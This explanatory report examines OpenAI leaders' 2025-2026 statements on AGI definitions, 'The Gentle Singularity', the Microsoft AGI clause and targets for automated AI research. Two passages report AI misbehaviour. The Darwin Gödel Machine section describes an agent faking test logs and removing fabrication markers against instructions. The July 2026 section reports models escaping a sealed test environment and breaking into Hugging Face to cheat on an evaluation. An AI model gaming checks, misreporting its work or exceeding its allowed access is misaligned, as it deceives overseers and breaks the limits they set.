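# What OpenAI's leaders said about AGI timelines and research automation in 2025

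## OpenAI's view of AGI by June 2025 and Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity"

OpenAI is the American company that released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Sam Altman co-founded the company in 2015 and is its chief executive. Jakub Pachocki, who led development of GPT-4, became its chief scientist in May 2024. In June 2025 Altman published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which he opened by announcing that the takeoff had started. In August he called AGI "not a super useful term". In October he and Pachocki set dates for automating AI research, with an intern-level system by September 2026 and a full researcher by March 2028.

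OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The charter's definition is probably harder to satisfy, since a system could be very clever in conversation and still fail at most jobs. Neither definition comes with a date, and OpenAI wrote in the charter only that the timeline for AGI's arrival "remains uncertain".

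Superintelligence is AI smarter than people. Pachocki describes it as smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes. Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI helps to build better AI. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems repeatedly develop their own more capable successors with little human work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. For example, a system with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

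### "Reflections", January 2025

Altman had raised expectations well before the June essay. On 5 January 2025, according to VentureBeat (2025), he published *Reflections*, a long blog post marking ChatGPT's second birthday. He wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence. Time interpreted "traditionally" using the definition in OpenAI's charter, and gave the example of a system that could run a complex coding project from start to finish.

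Knowing how to build AGI is a weaker claim than having built it, and VentureBeat pointed out that Altman gave no timeline. Some readers missed this distinction. Fortune (2025) reported that within two weeks, teasers from OpenAI employees had fed rumours that the company already had AGI, and that Altman told fans to cut their expectations "100x".

"Reflections" also contained a testable prediction. Altman wrote that in 2025 the first agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". By June he considered agents to have arrived because they could do "real cognitive work", an easier standard that did not include changing company output. That month the economics writer James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, looked for signs of a short timeline in broad economic data, business adoption and financial markets, and found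 none.

### What Altman claimed in the essay

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can turn back. Altman's reason for saying this was that the hardest scientific insights, the ones behind GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3, had already been made and would "take us very far".

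Altman's predictions in the essay are less definite for later years. He stated as fact that agents had arrived in 2025. He wrote that systems "that can figure out novel insights" would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. After that he made only general predictions, that one person would get much more done in 2030 than in 2020 and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

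"The Gentle Singularity" gives no date for AGI. It uses the term once, in an aside where Altman asks readers to imagine hearing in 2020 that the world would have "something close to AGI by 2025". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed from the pace of the essay's predictions that Altman's timeline was roughly "AI 2028".

Altman expected three feedback loops to drive all this. In the research loop, people use AI to do AI research faster, which yields better AI. He gave the example of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month. In the money loop, the value that AI creates pays for more data centres, which run more powerful systems, which create more value. The robot loop starts with a million humanoid robots made the old-fashioned way. Those robots would then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip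 plants and data centres. Altman expected the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity as data-centre production became automated.

The loops were at very different stages in June 2025. The money loop was visibly under way. The robot loop did not exist, though Altman thought it was not "that far off". The research loop was somewhere in between. Altman called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because using AI tools to build better AI is not the same as an AI system "completely autonomously updating its own code". In 2025 people still picked the research questions and decided what went into the next model. Economists at Google, MIT and elsewhere define the fuller stage as one where models can design, code or even train their own successors (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*).

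The distinction greatly affects how fast research can go. If people still do half of the work at their old pace, even infinitely fast AI on the other half only doubles the overall rate. Making a decade of progress in a month, which is 120 times faster, would require the human share to be very small. So "the takeoff has started" is a more modest claim than it sounds, because it only requires that AI is speeding up AI research somewhat. The word "larval" also implies that an adult stage will follow, and Altman gave no separate argument for that.

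### Would it feel gradual?

Altman called the singularity "gentle" because, he argued, people experience it gradually. New capabilities amaze people, then become routine, then become the minimum anyone expects, and so "the singularity happens bit by bit". He supported this by saying that an exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind from any point on it.

This is mathematically correct. If capability grows as $e^{kt}$, then capability ten years ahead is always $e^{10k}$ times today's, and capability ten years back is lower by the same factor, so no year marks a sudden break. But the argument holds only if $k$ stays fixed, and AI speeding up AI research is a reason to expect $k$ to rise. If that feedback is strong enough, growth is faster than exponential. For instance, if $k$ is proportional to the level already reached, the curve goes to infinity at a finite date, which is what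 "singularity" means in mathematics. It's hard to see how Altman can have both the smooth curve and a decade of research in a month.

Altman had offered the world's normality as evidence ("much less weird than it seems like it should be"). Mowshowitz called this the calm before the storm, since the world would become strange only once superintelligence was built. He also thought people had coped with existing AI mostly by ignoring it rather than adapting to it. Altman's essay offered the reassurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz noted that people did those things in 1000 BCE too, so the reassurance amounts to saying that people will be alive.

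Mowshowitz's most serious objection was that people can't adapt their way into competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. He argued that they adapted to earlier technologies because these were tools, which left people as the most capable agents around. His example was chess, where teams of humans and machines beat machines alone for a short while, until the humans stopped adding anything. He was equally unimpressed by Altman's safety plan, which was to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term) and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He complained that Altman named the hard part without addressing it and left the rest for "society" to discuss.

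Altman's best reply is that the essay predicts a gentle transition only if AI systems do what people want. He wrote that the safety issues do need solving, and he conceded that whole classes of jobs would go away. Given such systems, he claims only that change will reach people in steps small enough to respond to, as it did between 2020 and 2025, and that people will keep a role because they care about other people and not much about machines. Pethokoukis was sympathetic to a version of this, since important technologies have usually taken a long time to get from the lab into productivity figures. He also read the essay as persuasion, timed to answer warnings of mass job losses from Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. The reply addresses the complaint about pace but not the one about competition, where it relies entirely on the assumption that alignment has been solved.

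Later data hasn't shown which of the two views is right. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), based on a summer 2026 survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. The 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. For most workers, the change had been gentle so far. Altman's view predicts this, and so does Mowshowitz's for any date before superintelligence.

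### The evidence Fortune set beside the essay

Nine days after the essay appeared, Fortune's AI editor argued in *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) that new research gave the takeoff claim some support. He placed Altman in the "slow takeoff" camp and described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself. Jeff Clune, of the University of British Columbia and Google DeepMind, built it with a team from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI.

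The researchers test an agent on a coding benchmark and have it read its logs from the test. The agent proposes one change to its own code and implements it in Python, and the researchers test the new version. Every version that works goes into an archive, even if it scores below its parent, and the next round can start from anything in the archive. This keeps the search from getting stuck on a series of changes that stops producing improvements. After 80 generations, the score on SWE-Bench, a common coding test, had risen from 20% to 50%. On another test, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, compared with 16% for the best agent written by people. The improvements still worked when the researchers swapped in a different underlying model.

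That last result is impressive, but the experiment improved only the code wrapped around a language model, not the model itself, and people supplied the benchmark that defined "better". The result is good evidence that AI can improve AI software, which supports Altman's description of a larval stage, but it provides little evidence about whether such gains compound.

The agent's behavior counts against Altman's description of the singularity as "gentle". It sometimes reported running tests it had not run and produced fake logs of the results. When the researchers rewarded it for reducing these fabrications, the faked logs often declined, but in some cases the agent disobeyed explicit instructions and removed the markers used to detect them. The researchers caught this easily because they had a full record of every code change. Kahn concluded that Altman might be right about the event horizon,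 but that it remained to be seen whether the singularity would be gentle.

### Were scientists "two or three times more productive"?

Altman's evidence that the research loop had already started was a single sentence: "We already hear from scientists that they are two or three times more productive". The economist Robin Hanson asked why scientists' wages hadn't doubled or tripled too. This isn't a strong objection, since salaries follow output slowly and imperfectly (Mowshowitz put the question to an OpenAI model, and it gave similar reasons). Asking scientists how much time they save is a more direct test of the claim.

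Codreanu and colleagues did this in 2026, surveying 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The average reported saving was just under seven hours a week. On a 40-hour week, a scientist who saves seven hours does the old week's work in 33. If the saved hours are as productive as the rest, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{40}{40-7} \approx 1.2$$

To double output the saving would have to be 20 hours a week, and to triple it nearly 27.

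Most of the known problems with the factor of 1.2 suggest it is too high. The seven-hour average covers only researchers who reported a net saving, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have over-represented heavy AI users. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saving verifying AI output. If the seven hours don't already allow for that, taking off a quarter lowers the factor to about 1.15. In the other direction, hours saved don't include work that a scientist could not have done at all without AI.

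Other studies from autumn 2026 give Altman's claim more support in some fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) drew on 207,000 research sessions, and the company's economists modelled how much today's AI could increase scientific output if it were widely adopted. They estimated that output could rise to 1.96 times its previous level in computing, 2.02 times in statistics and 1.41 times in chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Nobody has observed these modelled gains, and they reach only the bottom of Altman's range, in computational fields, with AI more than a year ahead of what scientists had in June 2025. OpenAI's researchers studied 1,819 academic users and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Of those they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field (Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in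 *Science at the Frontier*), but this doesn't show how large the speed-up would be.

Altman may well have heard exactly what he reported. The scientists most likely to tell the head of OpenAI about their productivity are enthusiasts who write a lot of code, and a doubling is believable for some of them. But the claim was far off for scientists in general.

### The 2026 and 2027 predictions

The prediction for 2026 was much more accurate. The mathematics of autumn 2026 meets any reasonable definition of "novel insights", though Mowshowitz had fairly complained that the phrase could mean almost anything.

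On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Whether this supports Altman's prediction depends more on whose insight it was than on whether the proof is correct. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

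The second result is clearer evidence that Altman's prediction, which he qualified with "likely", was right. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a computer-checked version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before.

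The success is uneven, though. In *Claude-shaped science* (October 2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz wrote that academic scientists who try the models in their own work often "feel a disconnect" from such achievements. This is partly because some results are harder to check than others. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that a computer can check a proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a predicted protein in a lab and test it in a living system. In his survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

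The same bottleneck affects Altman's prediction about robots. He wrote that robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027, so as of December 2026 the prediction is still open, and the "may" makes it hard to prove wrong. It is also vague, since factory robots were doing tasks in the real world decades ago and he presumably meant something more general. Laboratory automation is a partial measure of progress. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds AI-run virtual labs, told Hall in September that the experiments robots can handle are "still fairly limited", mostly to some chemistry, and that automated labs can be prohibitively expensive. These robots are far from being able to run a supply chain, which Altman also predicted but without giving a year.

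### "In the singularity", July 2026

Thirteen months after the essay, Altman spoke without hedging. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast, in an interview released on the weekend of 25 July 2026. "This is the moment." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. For *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) asked Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, about Altman's remark. Jackson was not persuaded, saying that the models were pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI was still able to shut them down.

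A more basic objection concerns the meaning of "singularity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined it in 1993 as the point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, argue that current systems meet neither condition. A model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) do not change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. To improve it, people have to start another training run and supply the data. Riemer and Peter also think it makes no sense to compare AI with human intelligence, because AI far outdoes people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

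The point about frozen weights proves less than they suggest, because designing and training a successor would count as recursive self-improvement even if the model's own weights never changed. Their stronger point is that people still start and steer each round of improvement, which Altman had acknowledged in 2025 with the word "larval". To show that Vinge's singularity had begun, he would have needed evidence that people were now doing only a small share of the work, and a break-in at Hugging Face doesn't show that. The remark is much easier to defend on his own gradual version of the idea, mainly because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observed, each new capability can then count as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

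## Why Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025, two months after "The Gentle Singularity". On CNBC's *Squawk Box* that week, the interviewer asked Altman whether the new model moved the world any closer to AGI. "I think it's not a super useful term," he replied, according to CNBC's report the following Monday.

Altman's reason was that companies and individuals mean different things by "AGI". He said the problem with one definition, an AI that can do "a significant amount of the work in the world", is that the nature of work keeps changing. He concluded that "it doesn't really matter", and that people will rely on "this continuing exponential of model capability" for more and more things.

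CNBC also quoted Altman recommending "different levels" of progress over a yes-or-no question about AGI, but that quotation comes from a talk he gave in November 2024. The levels come from a five-step scale that OpenAI had shown its staff, as Fortune (2024) reported. Chatbots are level 1, human-level problem solvers are level 2 and agents are level 3. A level 4 system can help with invention, and a level 5 system can do the work of an entire organisation. These levels are more specific than "AGI", but people can still disagree about which of them count as AGI. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he told Bloomberg in January 2025 that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI".

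### What GPT-5 was missing

Altman had been more direct at a press briefing just before the launch, telling reporters that GPT-5 was not AGI but was "a significant step along the path to AGI", according to Semafor. In the fuller quotation in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, he called the model "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", but said that by most people's definition of AGI it was "still missing something quite important, or many things quite important".

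Altman's main example was that GPT-5 didn't keep learning after release. It could use what it had found within a conversation, or notes someone had saved for it, but its weights stayed fixed, so it didn't retain what it learned on the job as an employee would. Altman said continual learning was something that "to me feels like AGI".

This standard differs from the one in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work, so Altman's own usage illustrates his complaint about definitions. A system might meet the charter's standard without continual learning if its makers retrained it often enough, and a system that learned continually could still be worse than people at most jobs.

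### A retreat, or a complaint about a word?

Some observers heard the CNBC remark as a retreat. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, described "a wholesale vibe shift toward pragmatism". In January, Altman had been confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and Goldman recalled him saying in late 2024 that it might arrive in 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would come within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman thought GPT-5 was among the biggest causes of the change because it had "landed with a thud".

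The launch had gone badly. Users disliked GPT-5's colder personality so much that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told CNBC that GPT-5 was "incremental, not revolutionary". The Daily Upside wrote that OpenAI was "seemingly turning tail" on its mission, possibly because large language models might not lead to AGI.

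The dates don't fit this reading well. Altman gave the interview within about a day of the release, before most of the backlash. More importantly, he had made the same argument in early June at the Snowflake Summit, a data company's conference. "I think mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter," he said, according to AI Magazine (2025). He added that people define the term differently and that "the same person often will define it differently". He thought most people in 2020 would have called the ChatGPT of 2025 AGI.

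Altman was playing down the term months before GPT-5 came out, so the model's reception can't explain these earlier remarks. In his January interview with Bloomberg, the same month he wrote "Reflections", he called AGI "a very sloppy term". The month before, according to The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, he guessed that AGI would arrive "sooner than most people in the world think" and matter much less.

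The other reading is that Altman was complaining about a word and hadn't lengthened his timeline. At Snowflake he said that declaring "AGI victory in 2026 or 2028" mattered far less than "this one long, beautiful, shockingly smooth exponential", as AI Magazine quoted him. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose two people agree that capability doubles every $T$ years, but one sets the bar for AGI $c$ times higher than the other. They will declare AGI

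$$T \log_2 c$$

years apart. With a doubling time of one year and a bar four times higher, the gap is two years, the same as between 2026 and 2028. These two people expect exactly the same events and disagree only about what to call them.

On this picture, Altman would have lengthened his timeline by saying that progress was slowing, but he said the opposite both times. In June he expected the pace of the past five years to continue for at least five more, and in August he spoke of a "continuing exponential". CNBC reported that he still expected AI to produce new mathematical theorems and scientific discoveries within about two years, which turned out to be right. He was also planning to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. He had commercial reasons to sound optimistic, so this is better evidence of his forecasts than of his private beliefs.

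The weak point in Altman's argument is that capability isn't a single number. Continual learning may be a separate ability that GPT-5 lacked, in which case a smooth rise in test scores is little help in predicting when it will arrive. If AGI requires continual learning, the definition affects the date. Altman's comments at the launch briefing are therefore hard to reconcile with his claim that only the exponential matters. He also didn't say what the exponential measured, and he didn't offer a dated research target as a more useful alternative to a definition until October.

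The view that Altman was retreating is partly right. If Goldman's account of late 2024 is accurate, Altman had once thought AGI possible in 2025, and a model that was "still missing something quite important" in August made that unlikely. But he was already talking about 2026 or 2028 in June, so his timeline had slipped modestly before GPT-5.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told Goldman that OpenAI was muddying the term to avoid regulation, like "a cocaine salesman saying that it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug". The Snowflake remarks don't rebut this, since OpenAI could have wanted to avoid regulation in June as well as in August. But Tegmark agrees with Altman's defenders on the timeline. His charge gives no reason to expect AGI later, because he thinks OpenAI is still building more and more powerful models.

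### The contract with Microsoft

The definition of AGI had legal consequences for OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in the company, and its rights depended partly on whether AGI had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traced the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

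OpenAI and Microsoft had not published the contract in force between them in August 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare AGI. After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. It also could not use OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. OpenAI's October announcement supports the main points of this account. It lists three changes to the old terms: outside verification of AGI, Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI, and Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI independently.

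The contract apparently also defined AGI, in terms of profit. In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents given to investors, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. TechRepublic describes this threshold as an alternative to a declaration by the board, so it isn't clear how the two were meant to work together. The threshold has little to do with intelligence, since a very profitable chatbot could pass it.

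When Altman spoke to CNBC, Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause. Goldman also cited a Wired report that people inside OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could complicate a later declaration of AGI. So Altman had a commercial reason to be vague about whether GPT-5 counted as AGI, though there's no direct evidence that this influenced his answer.

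On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration, so OpenAI's board could no longer settle the matter alone. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI could still gain from reaching AGI, because some of Microsoft's other rights would end. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud would stay the exclusive home of OpenAI's developer interface. The revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or after 2030, whichever came first.

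The two companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but they revised the deal again in April. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had been removed, and The Decoder also reported its removal. OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

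### From "whooshing by" to "the AGI era"

Altman kept using the term after calling it unhelpful. On the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025, he proposed that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said. He was mostly suggesting how people should use the term, though the quote sounds like an announcement out of context. He regretted that "we never defined" AGI (presumably he meant the field, since OpenAI's charter had defined it in 2018) and wanted to do better with superintelligence.

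His candidate definition was a system that can do a better job than any person, even one using AI, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large lab. This is clearer than most definitions of AGI and sets a much higher bar, but it would be hard to test without giving the system one of those jobs. The podcast remark had no contractual effect either, because the October terms were still in force and a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel.

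By the next summer, Altman was again describing AGI as still to come. In July 2026, he called it "very close" on the podcast Invest Like the Best and put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 near the threshold, according to 龙's article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. That same month, he said that the singularity had already begun.

In August, Heath interviewed OpenAI's leaders for Time in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). According to the summary of a Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026), OpenAI estimates that it is 80% of the way to AGI. It's difficult to know what 80% means without an agreed end point. Days later, Altman was dismissive again, telling a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes's *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (2026),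 a machine-written blog post relaying a Guardian report.

These remarks contradict each other as forecasts, since AGI can't have already arrived in December and still be very close in July. They make more sense if Altman thinks the word has no fixed meaning and uses whichever sense suits the conversation. That makes them poor evidence of when he expects AGI.

Brockman was much more willing to use the term AGI when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that he personally believed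 OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, 2026).

Siegler thought Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term, which is close to what Altman had just called it. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have cut Microsoft off from future models. That clause had ended by September 2026, so Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting anyone's contractual rights. His case for Astra also rested on a different standard from the one Altman had applied to GPT-5. OpenAI's examples, which included laying out a circuit board and filling in a draft tax return, are relevant to the charter's test of economically valuable work, but they don't show that a model can keep learning after release.

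## The October 2025 targets for automating AI research

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) held an hour-long livestream on its research, products and data centres. Altman promised "an unusual level of transparency" about internal goals, and Pachocki gave two target dates for automating AI research. These dates were Altman's alternative to a definition of AGI, and he repeated them on X the next day.

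### What the two targets were

Pachocki said OpenAI's plan for September 2026 was to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of computing power. Its plan for March 2028 was to have "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a "fully automated AI researcher". On stage, Altman described the two targets more loosely, as "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" and "like a legitimate AI researcher".

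Altman's post added that the intern would be running on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. As an illustration, renting 200,000 GPUs for a year at an assumed price of $2 an hour each would cost $3.5 billion. OpenAI was therefore aiming either to run a very large number of copies of the intern or to build a system that does a very large amount of reasoning on each task, and neither speaker explained which.

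The intern only has to speed up OpenAI's researchers, who stay in charge, whereas the automated researcher has to deliver a project by itself. A system could keep improving at the intern's job without becoming able to do the automated researcher's, for example if it never learned when to drop a line of research. Both standards are vague, because Pachocki didn't say how much acceleration is "meaningful", how large a "larger" project is or how often the system has to succeed.

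### Pachocki's argument for the dates

Pachocki began by saying it was "possible" that deep learning (training large neural networks on data) was "less than a decade away" from superintelligence. He gave no probability and no basis for the figure, so the remark is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

He based his case for the two targets on time horizon, a measure of progress that had been lengthening rapidly for several years. He put current models at about five hours because they matched the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. He expected the horizon to keep lengthening through both better algorithms and scale.

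Pachocki particularly emphasised test-time compute, the computing a model does while working on a problem rather than during training. With more of it, a reasoning model can think for longer, try more approaches and check more of its work. He saw "orders and orders of magnitude to go" in test-time compute, since it would be reasonable to use entire data centres for something as important as a scientific breakthrough. The two targets added dates to the research loop that Altman had described in June.

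The step most open to doubt is that spending more compute will produce better results. In late 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a budget of 32 million tokens (pieces of words) per attempt at a task. Tokens beyond the first 5 million had only a modest effect. The test covered one model on one set of software tasks, and training can teach a model to use more thinking time well. Still, the result suggests that longer thinking alone wouldn't have taken the models of 2025 very far, and that progress depended heavily on the new algorithms.

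### What pace the dates require

Neither speaker attached a time horizon to either target, so the following is only an illustration. OpenAI later defined its research intern, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as handling some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Suppose that means three eight-hour days, or 24 working hours. Going from 5 hours to 24 in the 11 months to September 2026 requires a doubling time of

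$$T = \frac{11}{\log_2(24/5)} \approx 4.9 \text{ months}$$

Another 18 months at that rate, to March 2028, gives a horizon of $24 \cdot 2^{18/4.9} \approx 310$ working hours. The answer changes a lot with the doubling time after September 2026:

| Doubling time | Horizon in March 2028 | In full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 140 hours | under a month |
| 4.9 months | about 310 hours | nearly two months |
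| 3.6 months | about 770 hours | four and a half months |

METR's long-run trend for 2019 to 2025 has a doubling time of seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) more recently estimates 3.6 months. After a year and a half, these two rates give horizons that differ by more than a factor of five. It's also unclear which of the three horizons would be enough for "larger research projects", because many projects at AI companies take a team several months.

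If five hours was the right starting point, the intern target did not require unusually fast progress. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its trend with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. OpenAI could have progressed slightly more slowly than that and still reached 24 hours on time.

### Were models really at five hours?

METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time of the livestream was 2 hours 17 minutes, less than half of Pachocki's five hours. To produce these estimates, METR works out how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people, and has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, just short of five hours. In January METR raised the estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes,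 with an interval that reached eight hours, well past Pachocki's figure. In March METR (2026) described a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Much of the gap probably comes from what Pachocki was counting. Five hours is the length of a daily olympiad session, in which contestants work on three problems, so each problem takes less time. The problems are also self-contained and precisely stated, and a program can score the answers, which makes them ideal for training. Pachocki didn't give a success rate either. However, the best olympiad contestants are probably much faster than the professionals METR times, so five hours of their work could correspond to more than five hours on METR's scale.

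OpenAI used a lower number nine days later. Its post *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said AI could do software engineering tasks that take a person "more than an hour", and expected AI to do tasks that take days or weeks "soon". The post said current systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%", because they could beat the smartest people at some intellectual contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* also interpreted OpenAI's claims about expert-level problems as based on maths and coding olympiads.

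How ambitious the first target was depends on the starting point. From 2 hours 17 minutes, the time horizon would have to double every 3.2 months to reach 24 hours by September 2026, which is faster than even the four-month trend METR had found in recent models. From the revised 3 hours 34 minutes, it would have to double every 4.0 months, close to that trend.

### Why a longer horizon isn't autonomy

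A 310-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 310 hours, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. METR (2026) lists the idea that such a system works alone for two months among the common misreadings of its work.

At a 50% success rate, someone also has to find out which attempts failed. At 80% reliability the horizon is far shorter, and METR's figure for GPT-5 is 26 minutes. Some work needs 98% reliability or more before it's worth automating, and METR's tasks can't measure horizons at 99%. The tasks are also self-contained, while most jobs that take people months involve other people. METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction, so even a measured horizon of three years wouldn't show whether an AI could do a three-year job without a manager.

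Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. A research project mixes many kinds of work, and the system would need help with whichever kind it did worst.

Later evidence from real research work supports this caution. OpenAI reported that over half of the 4-8 hour tasks its agents completed in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than those OpenAI saw internally. These limitations are a much bigger problem for the 2028 target, which requires autonomy, than for an intern with a human supervisor.

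### Goals, forecasts and "When will AGI happen?"

Both speakers hedged the dates. Pachocki said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Altman called both targets "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." In his post he wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal".

Altman and Pachocki presented the dates as internal goals rather than forecasts. An organisation can sensibly plan around a date it has only a 30% chance of meeting if that moves people and chips to the right work. Neither speaker gave a probability, and "plausible" could mean 20% about as easily as 60%. So quoting March 2028 as OpenAI's predicted date for an automated researcher overstates what they said.

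Some statements were less hedged. Pachocki said he believed the intern was "actually quite close". In the section on data centres, where a confident forecast was most useful, Altman talked about Pachocki's work coming to fruition, "which we think it will".

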